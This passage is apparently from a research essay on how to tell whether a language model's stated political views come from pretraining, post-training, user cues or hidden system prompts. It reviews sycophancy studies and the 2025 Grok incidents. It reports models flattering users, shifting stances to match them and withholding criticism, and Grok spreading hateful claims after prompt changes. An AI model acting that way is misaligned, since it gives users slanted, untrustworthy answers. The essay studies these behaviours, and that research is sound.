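A test without a neutral option can't detect a neutral stance. The 2024 protocol maps every usable answer to one side or the other, a limitation its authors acknowledge. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, allow "neutral" and "not sure" as answers. They give a model each of 4,600 social media posts by politicians in five multiple-choice prompts, then have it write a reply and a comment. The five choices count as a signal only if at least four agree and none takes the opposing side. The researchers drop a post if the three methods (multiple choice, reply and comment) produce both support and opposition, or if no two methods produce the same stance.

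Dropping answers can also leave few to compare. In one check in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), 527 of 700 answers were refusals and the two judge models disagreed about how to label another 28, so the comparison of stances used 145 answers, about a fifth of the total. If 116 of those had supported a claim (an invented figure), support would be 80% among the stances but 17% among all answers, so readers need both numbers.

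The judge can also be wrong. In many cases in the same audit, one judge scored a bare "Yes" to the question "was it evil or not?" as 5 and the other scored it as 0. The judges saw each answer without the conversation around it. Osman and colleagues had people check their judge model, which had judged 31 of 35 replies correctly but only 28 of 35 comments.

A refusal says little about the balance of the pretraining text in any case, since post-training can make a model more neutral.

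### What an unstable answer could mean

If the answer on road charges fails these checks, the model may have no stance, so that small features of the prompt determine its answer, or the training text itself may vary with the phrasing. Suppose, as an invented example, that texts using "congestion charge" come mostly from planners and 80% are in favour, while texts using "driver tax" come mostly from opponents and 20% are in favour. A model that closely matched this training text would express support for the congestion charge and opposition to the driver tax, and so would fail a paraphrase test.

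Röttger and colleagues suggest that the models they tested fell between these extremes. On some propositions, a model gave the same answer under every prompt, as if the answers came from one settled character. On others, the answer changed with the prompt, as if each answer were drawn from a wider range of opinions.

Changes with no political meaning help tell the explanations apart. Planners and motorists use different words, but neither group favors the letter A or the second place in a list. If swapping the letters moves an answer as much as replacing "congestion charge" with "driver tax", the training text on road charges is probably not the reason for the shift. If only the change of words matters, and it moves the answer the same way under every instruction and label order, the second explanation becomes more likely.

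The size of the change also matters. Röttger and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, where a shift from 51% to 49% support looks the same as a shift from 95% to 5%. Repeated sampling at temperature 1 can distinguish the two. It matters less when a model's answers are already consistent. When Törnberg and Schimmel repeated their survey questions at temperature 1, most of the models gave the same letter each time for most questions. A hint about the user's politics, however, changed the answers substantially.

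One test would be to count the stances in the training text separately for each phrase and compare them with the model's answers to questions that use that phrase. If the model has learned a different stance for each phrase, then over many pairs of phrases it should agree more with the wording that has more support in the text. If its answers are just randomly unstable, there should be no such relation. A match would still be only a correlation, since post-training examples may use the same loaded phrases. To establish the cause, researchers would need to retrain the model with the balance of stances reversed for one phrase.

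Huang and colleagues found evidence that models' answers are stable under translation, which is an extreme kind of rewording. They subtracted the models' shared view of each story in each language, then looked for the closest match to each of the 48 resulting profiles, one for every model in every language. For 39 of them, the closest match was the same model in another language, compared with about five expected by chance. If the text in each language had shaped the answers separately, models answering in the same language should have resembled one another more. The result holds for choices between written-out statements. With free sentences, the count fell to 15, perhaps because those answers were mostly all-or-nothing and left less detail to compare.

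## Separating the model's stance from the user's view

A model can give the same answer each time a question is reworded and still be following the user's view. Someone who writes "I've always said drivers should pay. Don't you agree?" has shown the assistant which answer they want, and paraphrasing the question doesn't remove that cue. To measure how much the user's view contributes to the model's agreement, a researcher has to change what the user appears to think and keep everything else the same.

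### Asking as a supporter and as an opponent

The opposed-user test puts one question to the model in three kinds of fresh conversation, with many samples of each. Illustrative results for the question about road charges might look like this:

| What the user writes before the question | Answers that support road charges |
|---|---|
| "I think cities should charge drivers." | 80% |
| Nothing | 60% |
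| "I don't think cities should charge drivers." | 30% |

The model backs road charges 80% of the time when the user supports them and 60% of the time when the user gives no view, so the user's support adds 20 percentage points. The 50-point gap between how often the model backs road charges for supporters and for opponents measures the full effect of the user's stated view. Someone who had only talked to the model as a supporter couldn't tell it apart from a model that backs road charges 80% of the time regardless of who asks.

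Percentages can mislead when two models initially support a claim at different rates. Suppose an objection lowers the log-odds of support by one. A model that supported the claim half the time drops to 27%, while one that supported it 95% of the time drops only to 87%, although the objection moved both equally. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the starting position and the shift separately. They gave factual multiple-choice questions to 13 open checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. For each question they recorded how far ahead the model's own answer was, and how much of that lead a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B" removed. Post-training made the typical lead about two to twenty times as large. As a result, post-trained models changed their answers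 less often than base models when the suggestion came with the question, even though it reduced their lead by at least as much.

A model may move towards a user's view partly because the prompt mentions that view. In the same experiments, the sentence "One of the listed options is B" moved models at least half as far towards B as a professor's statement that the answer was B. A careful test therefore includes a version that mentions the view without endorsing it. *BASIL* (2025) adds a control in which a third party holds the opinion. Comparing that version with one in which the user holds it separates the effect of any stated opinion from the effect of the opinion being the user's.

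The subtraction describes the model's answers, but the model may have no separate answer of its own to recover. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that the model registers a user's stated opinion several layers before it retrieves an answer, and that the opinion then biases the retrieval.

### Who the user is and what the user thinks

Users can also reveal a view without stating it. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested stated and implied views separately, using 450 policy dilemmas about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. Each dilemma came with a short news item containing evidence for both sides. For example, an item about the effects of stricter air-quality standards reported a 22% rise in investment in new renewable projects and a 12% rise in manufacturers' compliance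 costs.

Thirteen models commented on each item under four conditions: the item alone, the item with a description of the user, the item with a first-person opinion from the left or the right, and the item with both. The descriptions covered nine political types from a Pew Research Center study, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives". Three judge models scored every comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), and Fu and colleagues subtracted the model's score for the item alone.

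All 13 models moved towards the politics they associated with the user's description, even when the user had stated no opinion. The largest shifts were about 9 points to the right and 7 to the left. Most models also moved towards a stated opinion, but often not the same models, as three of them illustrate:

| Model | Gap between right-wing and left-wing identities | Gap between right-wing and left-wing opinions |
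|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

The negative figure means that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shifted away from the user's view, writing a more left-wing comment when the user expressed a right-wing opinion.

Fu and colleagues conclude that susceptibility to one cue does not necessarily predict susceptibility to the other. Across the 13 models the rank correlation was −0.76, so the models that identity moved most tended to be the ones that opinion moved least, but 13 models are too few to establish a general rule. The study also put identities in the system prompt and opinions in the user's message. A 30-item follow-up swapped these positions and still found an effect, but it tested only identity on Qwen3-32B, which is sensitive to identity, and only opinion on Llama. It therefore can't show whether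 the weak effects would have stayed weak after the swap.

Identity and opinion together moved the models less than the sum of their separate effects. The average size of the combined shift ranged from 3.8 to 7.1 points across models, while the two separate shifts added up to between 6.6 and 10.5 points. The combined shift was usually close to the larger of the two separate shifts. The limits of the scale may explain a little of this, because a shift of 10.5 points from a neutral comment would go past the end of the scale.

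When a user's stated identity conflicted with the side they argued for, the models sometimes followed the identity. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved almost 7 points to the right for a "Committed Conservative" who argued for the left. These results are the least secure in the study, because the judges agreed with one another less about these cases and at least one narrative doesn't argue its assigned side. A supposedly right-wing plea about family leave ends by calling for paid leave as a right. If other narratives have the same fault, a model that followed the user's actual words would appear to have followed the identity.

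An identity can also move an answer without making it look one-sided. The judges flagged 18% of the ordinary comments for treating one position as the only defensible one. The figure rose to 38% after a stated opinion but only to 30% after an identity. (A persona assigned to the model itself changed its starting point but hardly changed how far a user could move it.)

Assistants that remember earlier conversations may have information about a user's politics before the test begins. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and gave them to several models as context. User summaries like those a memory feature stores increased over-agreeable personal advice by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% in Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference in GPT 5.1. Political explanations mirrored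 users' views more only when the model could infer those views. Anyone running the opposed-user test should therefore switch memory off, so that the model has no record of the user's views in the "no opinion" condition.

### Loaded words, premises and grammar

A question can convey the user's view. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten disputed topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They changed either the terms in a question ("undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants"), its premise (immigration as a strain on services or as a source of growth), or a short biography of the user. They scored the models' stances on a five-point scale.

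Switching the terms from one side's vocabulary to the other's moved the average stance by 0.74 points, and switching premises moved it by 1.14. Switching terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of pairs on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed in fewer than 1%.

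Biographies changed the models' answers mainly when they stated the user's politics. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Race, gender, age and education had small and inconsistent effects. Fu and colleagues found large identity effects, which fits this result because their descriptions of users included party loyalties and policy views.

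The three effects may have different causes. A premise gives the model something to agree with, and because the two premises in the multiple-choice version were separate statements, a model could accept both without contradicting itself. Loaded terms are the most likely to reflect the training text directly. A model could learn the stance that usually accompanies a term such as "congestion charge" or "driver tax" without any tendency to please the user. One test would be to put the term in a quoted official form and keep the user's own words neutral. If the answer still changed, the learned association between term and stance would be the better explanation.

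Grammar adds pressure of its own. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, appended a nudge to each question, such as "I think maybe it's A", and then the opposite nudge in the same grammatical form. They summarize the result as

*S* = log₁₀ [P(yes | nudge towards yes) / P(yes | nudge towards no)].

A score of zero means the direction of the nudge made no difference, and a score of 1 means the model said yes ten times as often when nudged towards yes as when nudged away from it. The illustrative figures for road charges, 80% and 30%, give 0.43. Counting the answers that don't support road charges instead gives log₁₀(0.7/0.2), or 0.54, so the score depends partly on which answer the researcher counts.

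On contested questions such as whether video games make children smarter, Llama 4 Scout scored 0.64 and Gemma 3 4B scored 0.66. Both said yes more than four times as often when nudged towards yes. Commands had the most reliable effect, and for Gemma this effect grew from 0.26 with hesitant wording to 0.86 with confident wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to answer against the nudge. When the nudge was a confident question, it scored −0.97, saying yes about nine times as often when the user pushed towards no.

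The highest score in the study, 5.97 for Mistral Large 3, is less informative than it seems. With 500 questions, a single yes against the nudge would have kept the score below 2.7, so Mistral must have given none. The size of the score therefore comes from the tiny constant that Bhalla and Gligorić add to avoid dividing by zero.

Telling a model to ignore the user's opinion cannot replace measuring its answers with the user on each side of the question. Bhalla and Gligorić tried the instruction "Do not be sycophantic", which reduced the effect in some models and increased it in others. Having the model first work out what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite brought the effect close to zero in most models, but it pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 further against the user.

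### Arguments and feelings

Separating the model's stance from the user's view is harder when the user gives reasons, because a good argument should sometimes change the model's answer. Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, gave four models the 62 Political Compass propositions with and without an argument for or against each one. On a scale from −2 to +2, the models' answers changed by an average of 0.48 to 1.44 points, depending on the model and on whether the argument came with the question or after a first answer.

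Those averages don't show whether a model moved toward the argument or away from it. Command R moved toward it, as expected. Its mean stance was −0.38 with no argument, 0.39 with a supporting one and −1.04 with an opposing one. But Llama 3.2 became slightly more favourable when given an opposing argument, moving from −0.31 to 0.07, and DeepSeek-R1's mean barely changed with supporting arguments. Kaur calls the general pattern sycophantic, but the models could equally be responding to reasons. Telling the two apart would require arguments of the same quality attributed to the user and to someone the user disagrees with.

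The user's mood can also shape an answer. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) showed seven models 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models first judged each post as a stranger's story and then replied to it as the user's own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 27.7% of its critical judgments from the user, and Llama 3.3 70B withheld 46.3%. The models rarely changed in the opposite direction.

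This comparison changed the request as well as the person. The model was asked to evaluate the stranger's story, but the user's post came with no request, and a model may leave out a judgment nobody asked for. The evidence on mood is cleaner because neither version asked for an evaluation. Telling the model that the user had been feeling lonely increased withheld criticism by a further 12.9 percentage points on average. Mentioning distress added 10.3 points and mentioning joy added 7.8, so mentioning any feeling accounted for much of the effect.

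### Turning neutral instead of agreeing

Li and colleagues also tested the models on 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions. The models seldom switched from disagreement to agreement, and more often stopped taking a position. When the user was angry, GPT-4o's rate of moving from disagreement to no stance rose by 63 percentage points, although it had initially disagreed with only about 38 of the posts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also moved from disagreement to no stance more often when the user's mood was negative, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed little.

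Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, found neutral responses even without emotional pressure. They tested three models from 2024 on 353 opinions about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism, each introduced with "One of my friends thinks that". In English, Claude 3.5 Haiku was neutral on 328 and agreed with 11, while GPT-4o mini was neutral on 251 and agreed with 63. Gemini 1.5 Flash mostly disagreed. Older models such as GPT-3.5 had often agreed with the same opinions.

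The result is weaker evidence against sycophancy than it looks. A friend's opinion puts less pressure on the model than the user's own, and without a matching set of reversed opinions, we can't tell whether the 63 agreements were GPT-4o mini's default stance. The decline also depended on language, since GPT-4o mini agreed with 160 of the opinions in Arabic. Newer models still give different answers to the same questions. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured gaps of 0.61 and 0.68 points in Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which are smaller than the gaps in the open models they tested.

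For the opposed-user test, this means counting neutral answers separately. Suppose the model in the first example gave 60% support, 10% opposition and 30% neutral answers when the user had no opinion, and 30% support, 15% opposition and 55% neutral answers when the user objected. Support fell by 30 points, but opposition, the user's view, rose by only 5. A researcher would therefore report a small effect if they measured agreement with the user, but a large one if they measured lost support.

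### Where sycophancy comes from

Researchers have traced sycophancy to both pretraining and post-training. For *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues wrote prompts in which users introduced themselves as holding a view on politics, philosophy or language research and then asked a question about it. According to Yao and colleagues' summary, large pretrained models already agreed with the user, and RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. In 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist repeated part of the experiment on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Clear agreement appeared only in later models that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions.

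Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a cause of sycophancy in human judgments. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and then used the features to predict which response people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also tended to prefer more truthful responses. When the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to select responses or train a model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so they concluded that earlier training stages had probably contributed.

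A small preference among judges can have a large effect on a model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the standard formula for the best policy under RLHF, in which training multiplies the base probability of each response by *e*^(*βr*) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The response's reward is *r*, and *β* measures how strongly training favors higher reward. Agreement with the user becomes more common exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average value of *e*^(*βr*) than the others.

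In a hypothetical case where *β* = 1 and every agreeing response earns one extra unit of reward, training multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*, about 2.7. A model that agreed with users 60% of the time would then agree 80% of the time, while a model that agreed 1% of the time would reach only 2.7%. Preference optimization therefore changes the agreement rate most where the base model was undecided, as it may well be on disputed policies.

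In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly judges favour agreement in three datasets. For each dataset, they took the share of comparisons in which judges preferred the more agreeable response and subtracted the share in which judges preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in the dataset Sharma and colleagues had used, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws annotators from five countries. Most of the agreement was with claims that deserved it, and they argue that this weakens the idea that judges simply like flattery.

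Their figures for disputed moral claims are less reassuring, at 14.7, 19.6 and 3.3 points in the same three datasets. All three groups of judges favoured agreement more on these claims, where a model's stance is hardest to check, than they did overall. Automated judges can add to this tendency. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against grading rules that emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness, inappropriate agreement ended up about 3 points higher than under rules that played those values down.

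Yao and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the competing accounts. They found that base models already gave weight to a claim that came with the question, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. Post-training mostly kept the order in which models ranked such sources, but it changed how they responded to objections. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models they could test mostly kept their correct answers. Every post-trained model gave up correct answers more often than its base did, and the released models gave up more than half of those they held least firmly.

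On this account, Perez and colleagues measured a habit that comes from pretraining, while studies of chatbots that back down measured a different one that post-training adds. The experiments used factual questions and mostly models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the division may not hold for political opinions or the largest models. The division also varied between training recipes. In one model family, supervised fine-tuning produced the most backing down and preference optimization reduced it. In another, backing down increased at every stage.

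### What the user's pull says about the text

If models learn sycophancy from their training data, the user's influence on a model's answers is also evidence about that data. But it may show how people respond to each other rather than which side they take on an issue.

Suppose a base model has learned from online discussions of road charges. In a fraction *s* of replies, the writer sides with the opening post whatever it argues. The other replies come from people who ignore the post, and a share *b* of them support road charges. A well-fitted model would then support road charges with probability

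*s* + (1 − *s*)*b* after a supportive post, and (1 − *s*)*b* after a hostile one.

Subtracting the second probability from the first leaves only *s*. With *s* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.6, the two probabilities are 80% and 30%, as in the first table. With *s* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2, they are 60% and 10%. The pull is 50 points in both cases, although most of the independent writers support road charges in the first case and oppose them in the second. We can still recover *b* from the level of support. In the first case, dividing the 30% by 1 − *s* gives 0.6.

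Real assistants don't follow this formula closely enough for anyone to recover *b* that way. Under the formula, a model already in favour of a policy should move further when the user objects than when the user endorses it. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that liberal biographies moved answers towards what they called the pro side, and most audits place language models left of centre, so pushes against that side should have had the larger effect. Instead, wording that favoured the pro side moved answers by 0.74 points from the survey baseline, compared with 0.23 for wording against it. Post-training could explain this, as could differences between the survey questions and the reworded ones.

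Sycophancy learned from judges is even less connected to the pretraining text. If judges reward agreement itself, training makes the model more likely to agree with both supporters and opponents of road charges, whatever views of the policy appear on the web. The strength of this tendency then depends on who the judges were and what they were asked to do, which would fit the difference between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment.

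A general habit of agreeing should affect every topic about equally, so it does not easily explain differences between topics. Changing the terms moved answers by 1.10 points on the war in Gaza and 1.01 on gun control, but by only 0.28 on immigration. The training text may be part of the reason, if opposing sides use more distinct vocabularies in some disputes than in others. Even then, the differences would not show how much of the text each side wrote, because vocabularies can be just as distinct when one side wrote nine-tenths of it as when each wrote half.

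## Ruling out the system prompt and other hidden instructions

Asking a model the same question as a supporter and then as an opponent shows how much the user's stated view changes its answer, but not what instructions the company wrote before the conversation began. A system prompt that favours road charges comes before both questions and can raise support for them in both answers.

A model's reply depends on its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and on all the text in its input. The user's question is often a small part of that text, and the rest can change the view the model states even though the weights stay the same.

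| Source of the text | How it could lead to "I agree" on road charges | Check | What can stay unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The company asks for answers that favour less traffic | Use the programming interface (API) with no system prompt, and read any published prompt | Instructions the company adds elsewhere or hasn't published |
| Persona | Someone has set the model up as a cycling campaigner | Remove custom instructions and characters | A character the model learned in post-training |
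| Saved memory | A stored note says the user cycles to work | Clear the memory or open a new account | Other account details, such as location |
| Web search | The top results come from a campaign for road charges | Turn search off, then compare with it on | How the search engine chose and ranked the results |

The API lets developers send text to a model without using the chat app. In an invented example, an assistant supports road charges in 15% of its answers in the app, 55% through the API with no system prompt, and 17% through the API with the company's published prompt pasted in. The published prompt then explains nearly all of the difference. If the last figure were 50%, the researcher would have to look for another cause in the app, such as unpublished instructions or a different version of the model.

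A model may receive more than the question even when the system prompt is left empty, because the company that runs the API could add text. A researcher can avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own machine, but the software that formats the conversation may still insert a default system prompt. Printing the exact text that reaches the model will show whether it did.

Memory is hard to detect from the answers alone. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that under OpenAI's current guidelines, its models should adjust to a user's history without overgeneralizing, and use that information silently or naturally where possible. An answer that draws on a stored note about cycling may therefore contain no sign of it. Search sources are often visible, but they change from day to day, and one side may dominate them, for instance when most come from state media.

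### A political persona in the system prompt

Fu and colleagues also gave five of their 13 models a political persona of their own. They put a description of one of three groups from the Pew typology in the system prompt: the Outsider Left, the centrist Stressed Sideliners, or the Faith and Flag Conservatives. The models then commented on the same news items, with and without a user identity and a user opinion. An analysis of variance estimated how much of the variation in the left–right scores went with each factor, in percent:

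| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-32B | Mistral Small 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's persona | 24.9 | 11.2 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 11.2 |
| User's identity | 6.4 | 14.5 | 4.2 | 13.1 | 12.3 |
| User's opinion | 5.7 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Combinations of the three | 1.9 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Remainder | 61.1 | 62.0 | 64.0 | 58.2 | 66.4 |

The persona explained more of the variance in scores than either user cue did in three models. In o4-mini the user's identity explained more, and in Mistral the two were nearly equal. A share of 24.9% means that the average scores under the three personas typically lay about half a standard deviation from the overall average, and a share of 11.2% means about a third. Most of the remaining variance reflects differences between the news items, so a persona shifted a model's average score without making it take the same position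 on everything.

Having a persona made almost no difference to how far users could move a model, explaining only 0.1% to 1.3% of the variation in the size of the shifts. Suppose a conservative user moves a model with no persona from 0 to +4, and a progressive user moves it to −4. If a left-wing persona starts the model at −3, the same users would move it to about +1 and −7. The gap between the two results is 8 points either way, so a researcher couldn't detect the persona from the gap alone.

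The user's identity was also in the system prompt, which makes that part of the experiment a rough stand-in for saved memory. A real memory feature would usually store scattered facts instead of a full political profile, so its effect may well be smaller. The personas were openly partisan, so the shares in the table don't measure the effect of an ordinary company prompt.

### Grok in May and July 2025

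Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X as well as private questions. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, and continued for a few hours. One of the posts came from a baseball podcast that wanted Gunnar Henderson's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

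xAI said that someone had modified the bot's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company reversed the change and admitted that whoever made it had got around its review process, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts.

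SpaceDaily reports that when a user asked Grok why it was obsessed with the topic, it replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it. A model can repeat instructions from its input, so a reply like this is worth following up. But it is weak evidence on its own, because a model can also produce a plausible but wrong explanation. xAI confirmed that there was an instruction but denied having approved it.

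The cause of the July incident is harder to determine. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Grok then posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line on 8 July (NPR, 2025, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*) and paused Grok's replies on X that evening.

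xAI later blamed different lines. Its explanation, in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, was that a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought a set of old instructions back into use for 16 hours. To find the lines responsible, xAI's staff ran ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changes. Their statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, names three lines. One told Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending "people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone and context of the post, and another to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. By xAI's account, these lines made Grok reinforce whatever views earlier posts in the thread contained, including hate speech.

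Reading the published prompt would probably not have revealed this cause. xAI had not expected the old instructions to be active, and anyone searching the public version would have found the "politically incorrect" line and had little reason to look further. The incident also suggests that Fu and colleagues' result may not apply to all system prompts. Their personas barely changed how far users moved a model, but an instruction to match users' tone apparently made Grok much easier to move.

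### What an overnight change can show

Pretraining a large model takes weeks or months, and users receive the result as a new model. If the same model raises a topic on Wednesday that it didn't raise on Tuesday, the difference can't come from its pretraining text, which was the same on both days. It could come from a new instruction, which takes effect with the next reply.

A problem can also start suddenly because the company switched to a newly trained version or because the news changed what a search returns. In July, the timing alone could not rule out a new version, because Musk had announced on 4 July that Grok had improved "significantly", as Maginative notes. Two problems can also appear close together without sharing a cause. Grok also questioned the Holocaust death toll in May, and The Decoder (2025) pointed out that xAI hadn't said whether the same prompt change caused this.

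The evidence that hidden instructions caused a stance is stronger if the stance disappears when the company reverses one known change and leaves the model alone. The May incident comes close to this. The July incident doesn't, because xAI switched off Grok's replies, which would have stopped the posts whatever their cause. The claim that the old instructions caused the July posts therefore rests on xAI's own ablations. xAI named the lines but didn't say how much each contributed, and it had an obvious interest in blaming a software update instead of its model.

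### Can an instruction only bring out what a model has learned?

Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that Grok's July posts were not surprising, since developers initially train such models on unfiltered online data. ("Unfiltered" is too strong as a general description, since Ettinger and colleagues removed a lot of text for Olmo 3.) Musk also pointed to the model, writing after several hours of trying to fix the problem with the system prompt that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level." But in its apology, quoted by Wccftech, xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model."

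Hidden instructions and training data can both explain a model's stated agreement, if the instructions trigger it and the model's weights make it possible. If an instruction can only bring out what a model has already learned, even a prompted stance is evidence about the training data.

Taken literally, the premise is false, because the input can supply the material. A model given three reasons to oppose a bridge toll in an invented town can argue against the toll even though it appears nowhere in the training text. Grok also had such material in its input. xAI said the update made the bot refer directly to existing posts, some of them extremist, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

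The objection is right about more general abilities. A model can't argue well against tolls unless it has learned a good deal about tolls and arguments. But this supports only the claim that the training text contains some relevant material. The same model can argue for tolls under one prompt and against them under another. If each answer proves that the model learned the arguments it used, then it learned both sets, and neither answer shows which side most of the texts took.

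A model's prompted stance is better evidence about its training when the prompt doesn't name that stance. According to xAI, the instruction in May specified Grok's response, so we can infer almost nothing about pretraining from that response. The three prompt lines from July don't mention Jews or Hitler. If the surrounding posts didn't supply the antisemitism either, Grok must have learned during training to connect it with blunt talk about political correctness.

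A newspaper headline or a forum username can change a model's odds of supporting road charges. Similarly, a system prompt that asks for plain speaking could make the model oppose them if self-described plain speakers in the training text mostly do, even when most other texts are in favour. That opposition would be evidence about one part of the training text, not about its overall balance.

xAI could separate copying from learned associations by running the three lines on threads that contain no extremist posts. Another test is to give a model instructions that go against its stance. If it keeps supporting road charges when the system prompt asks it to oppose them, the prompt isn't the source of its support, and the weights become a likelier one. Musk's failed attempts to fix Grok would count as evidence of this kind if xAI had published the prompts and the results.

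### Rules in the prompt and rules in the weights

A model keeps the rules it learned in post-training even when every instruction is removed from its input. OpenAI publishes the behaviour it wants in a document called the Model Spec. Under the version of 29 October 2026, models should approach questions objectively by default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that users and developers can explicitly request a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. Under these rules, ChatGPT should argue for road charges on request but not volunteer its agreement.

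Anthropic trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour. In its 2026 update on election safeguards, Anthropic says that during training it rewards responses that reflect a chosen set of values and traits. It also adds explicit instructions on political neutrality to the system prompt of every conversation on Claude.ai, its chat app. One instruction tells Claude to avoid "unsolicited political opinions", according to *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness*. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (October 2026) refers readers back to this approach.

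A system prompt affects only the product that uses it, while a trained rule affects every product that uses the model. If Claude declines to take a side on road charges in the app but takes one through the API, the app's instructions are the likely reason. If it declines in both places, a trained rule is more likely, although pretraining or an instruction the researcher can't see could have the same effect.

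Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that training has instilled it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and *Claude's constitution* (2026), the document that guides Anthropic's training of Claude, contains a similar warning. *SpecEval* (2025) audited how well 16 models from early 2025 and before followed their developers' published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84% on Anthropic's rules, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's. GPT-4.1 did worse on avoiding political manipulation, though OpenAI's models were comparatively good at presenting varied political opinions.

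A model that says "I agree" about road charges without being asked may therefore be failing to follow a rule it learned in training. Turning off the system prompt, memory and search can't show whether its position came from pretraining or post-training.

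## Comparing the model before and after post-training

Once the system prompt, memory and search have been ruled out, an assistant's support for road charges must come from its weights, which both pretraining and post-training shaped. To separate their effects, a researcher can ask the base model and the assistant built from it the same question. Checkpoints saved between training stages help narrow down which stage changed the answer. For example, *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) uses survey questions to compare four checkpoints of one 70-billion-parameter model: the Llama 3.1 base model, then versions saved after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

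The comparison assumes the base model hasn't already learned from assistants, which isn't always true. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) notes that the makers of Qwen2.5 used earlier Qwen assistants to filter its pretraining data and write part of it. A stance those assistants acquired in post-training could then look as if it came from pretraining.

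### Questioning a model that doesn't answer questions

A base model continues text, so it may respond to "Should cities charge drivers?" with five more questions, as if it were writing a questionnaire. Rozado encountered this problem in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), which reports the results of 11 political quizzes for 24 chat models and for five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. On average, 42% of the base models' responses contained no usable answer, compared with 11% for the chat models. An automatic classifier's labels matched Rozado's own for only 56% of sampled base-model responses, compared with 93% for the chat models.

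Other researchers have had similar trouble. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026), base models asked for a single rating often listed several. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) begins every experiment with supervised fine-tuning, because a base model first has to learn to reply with an option number. The fine-tuned model is easier to question but is no longer the base model.

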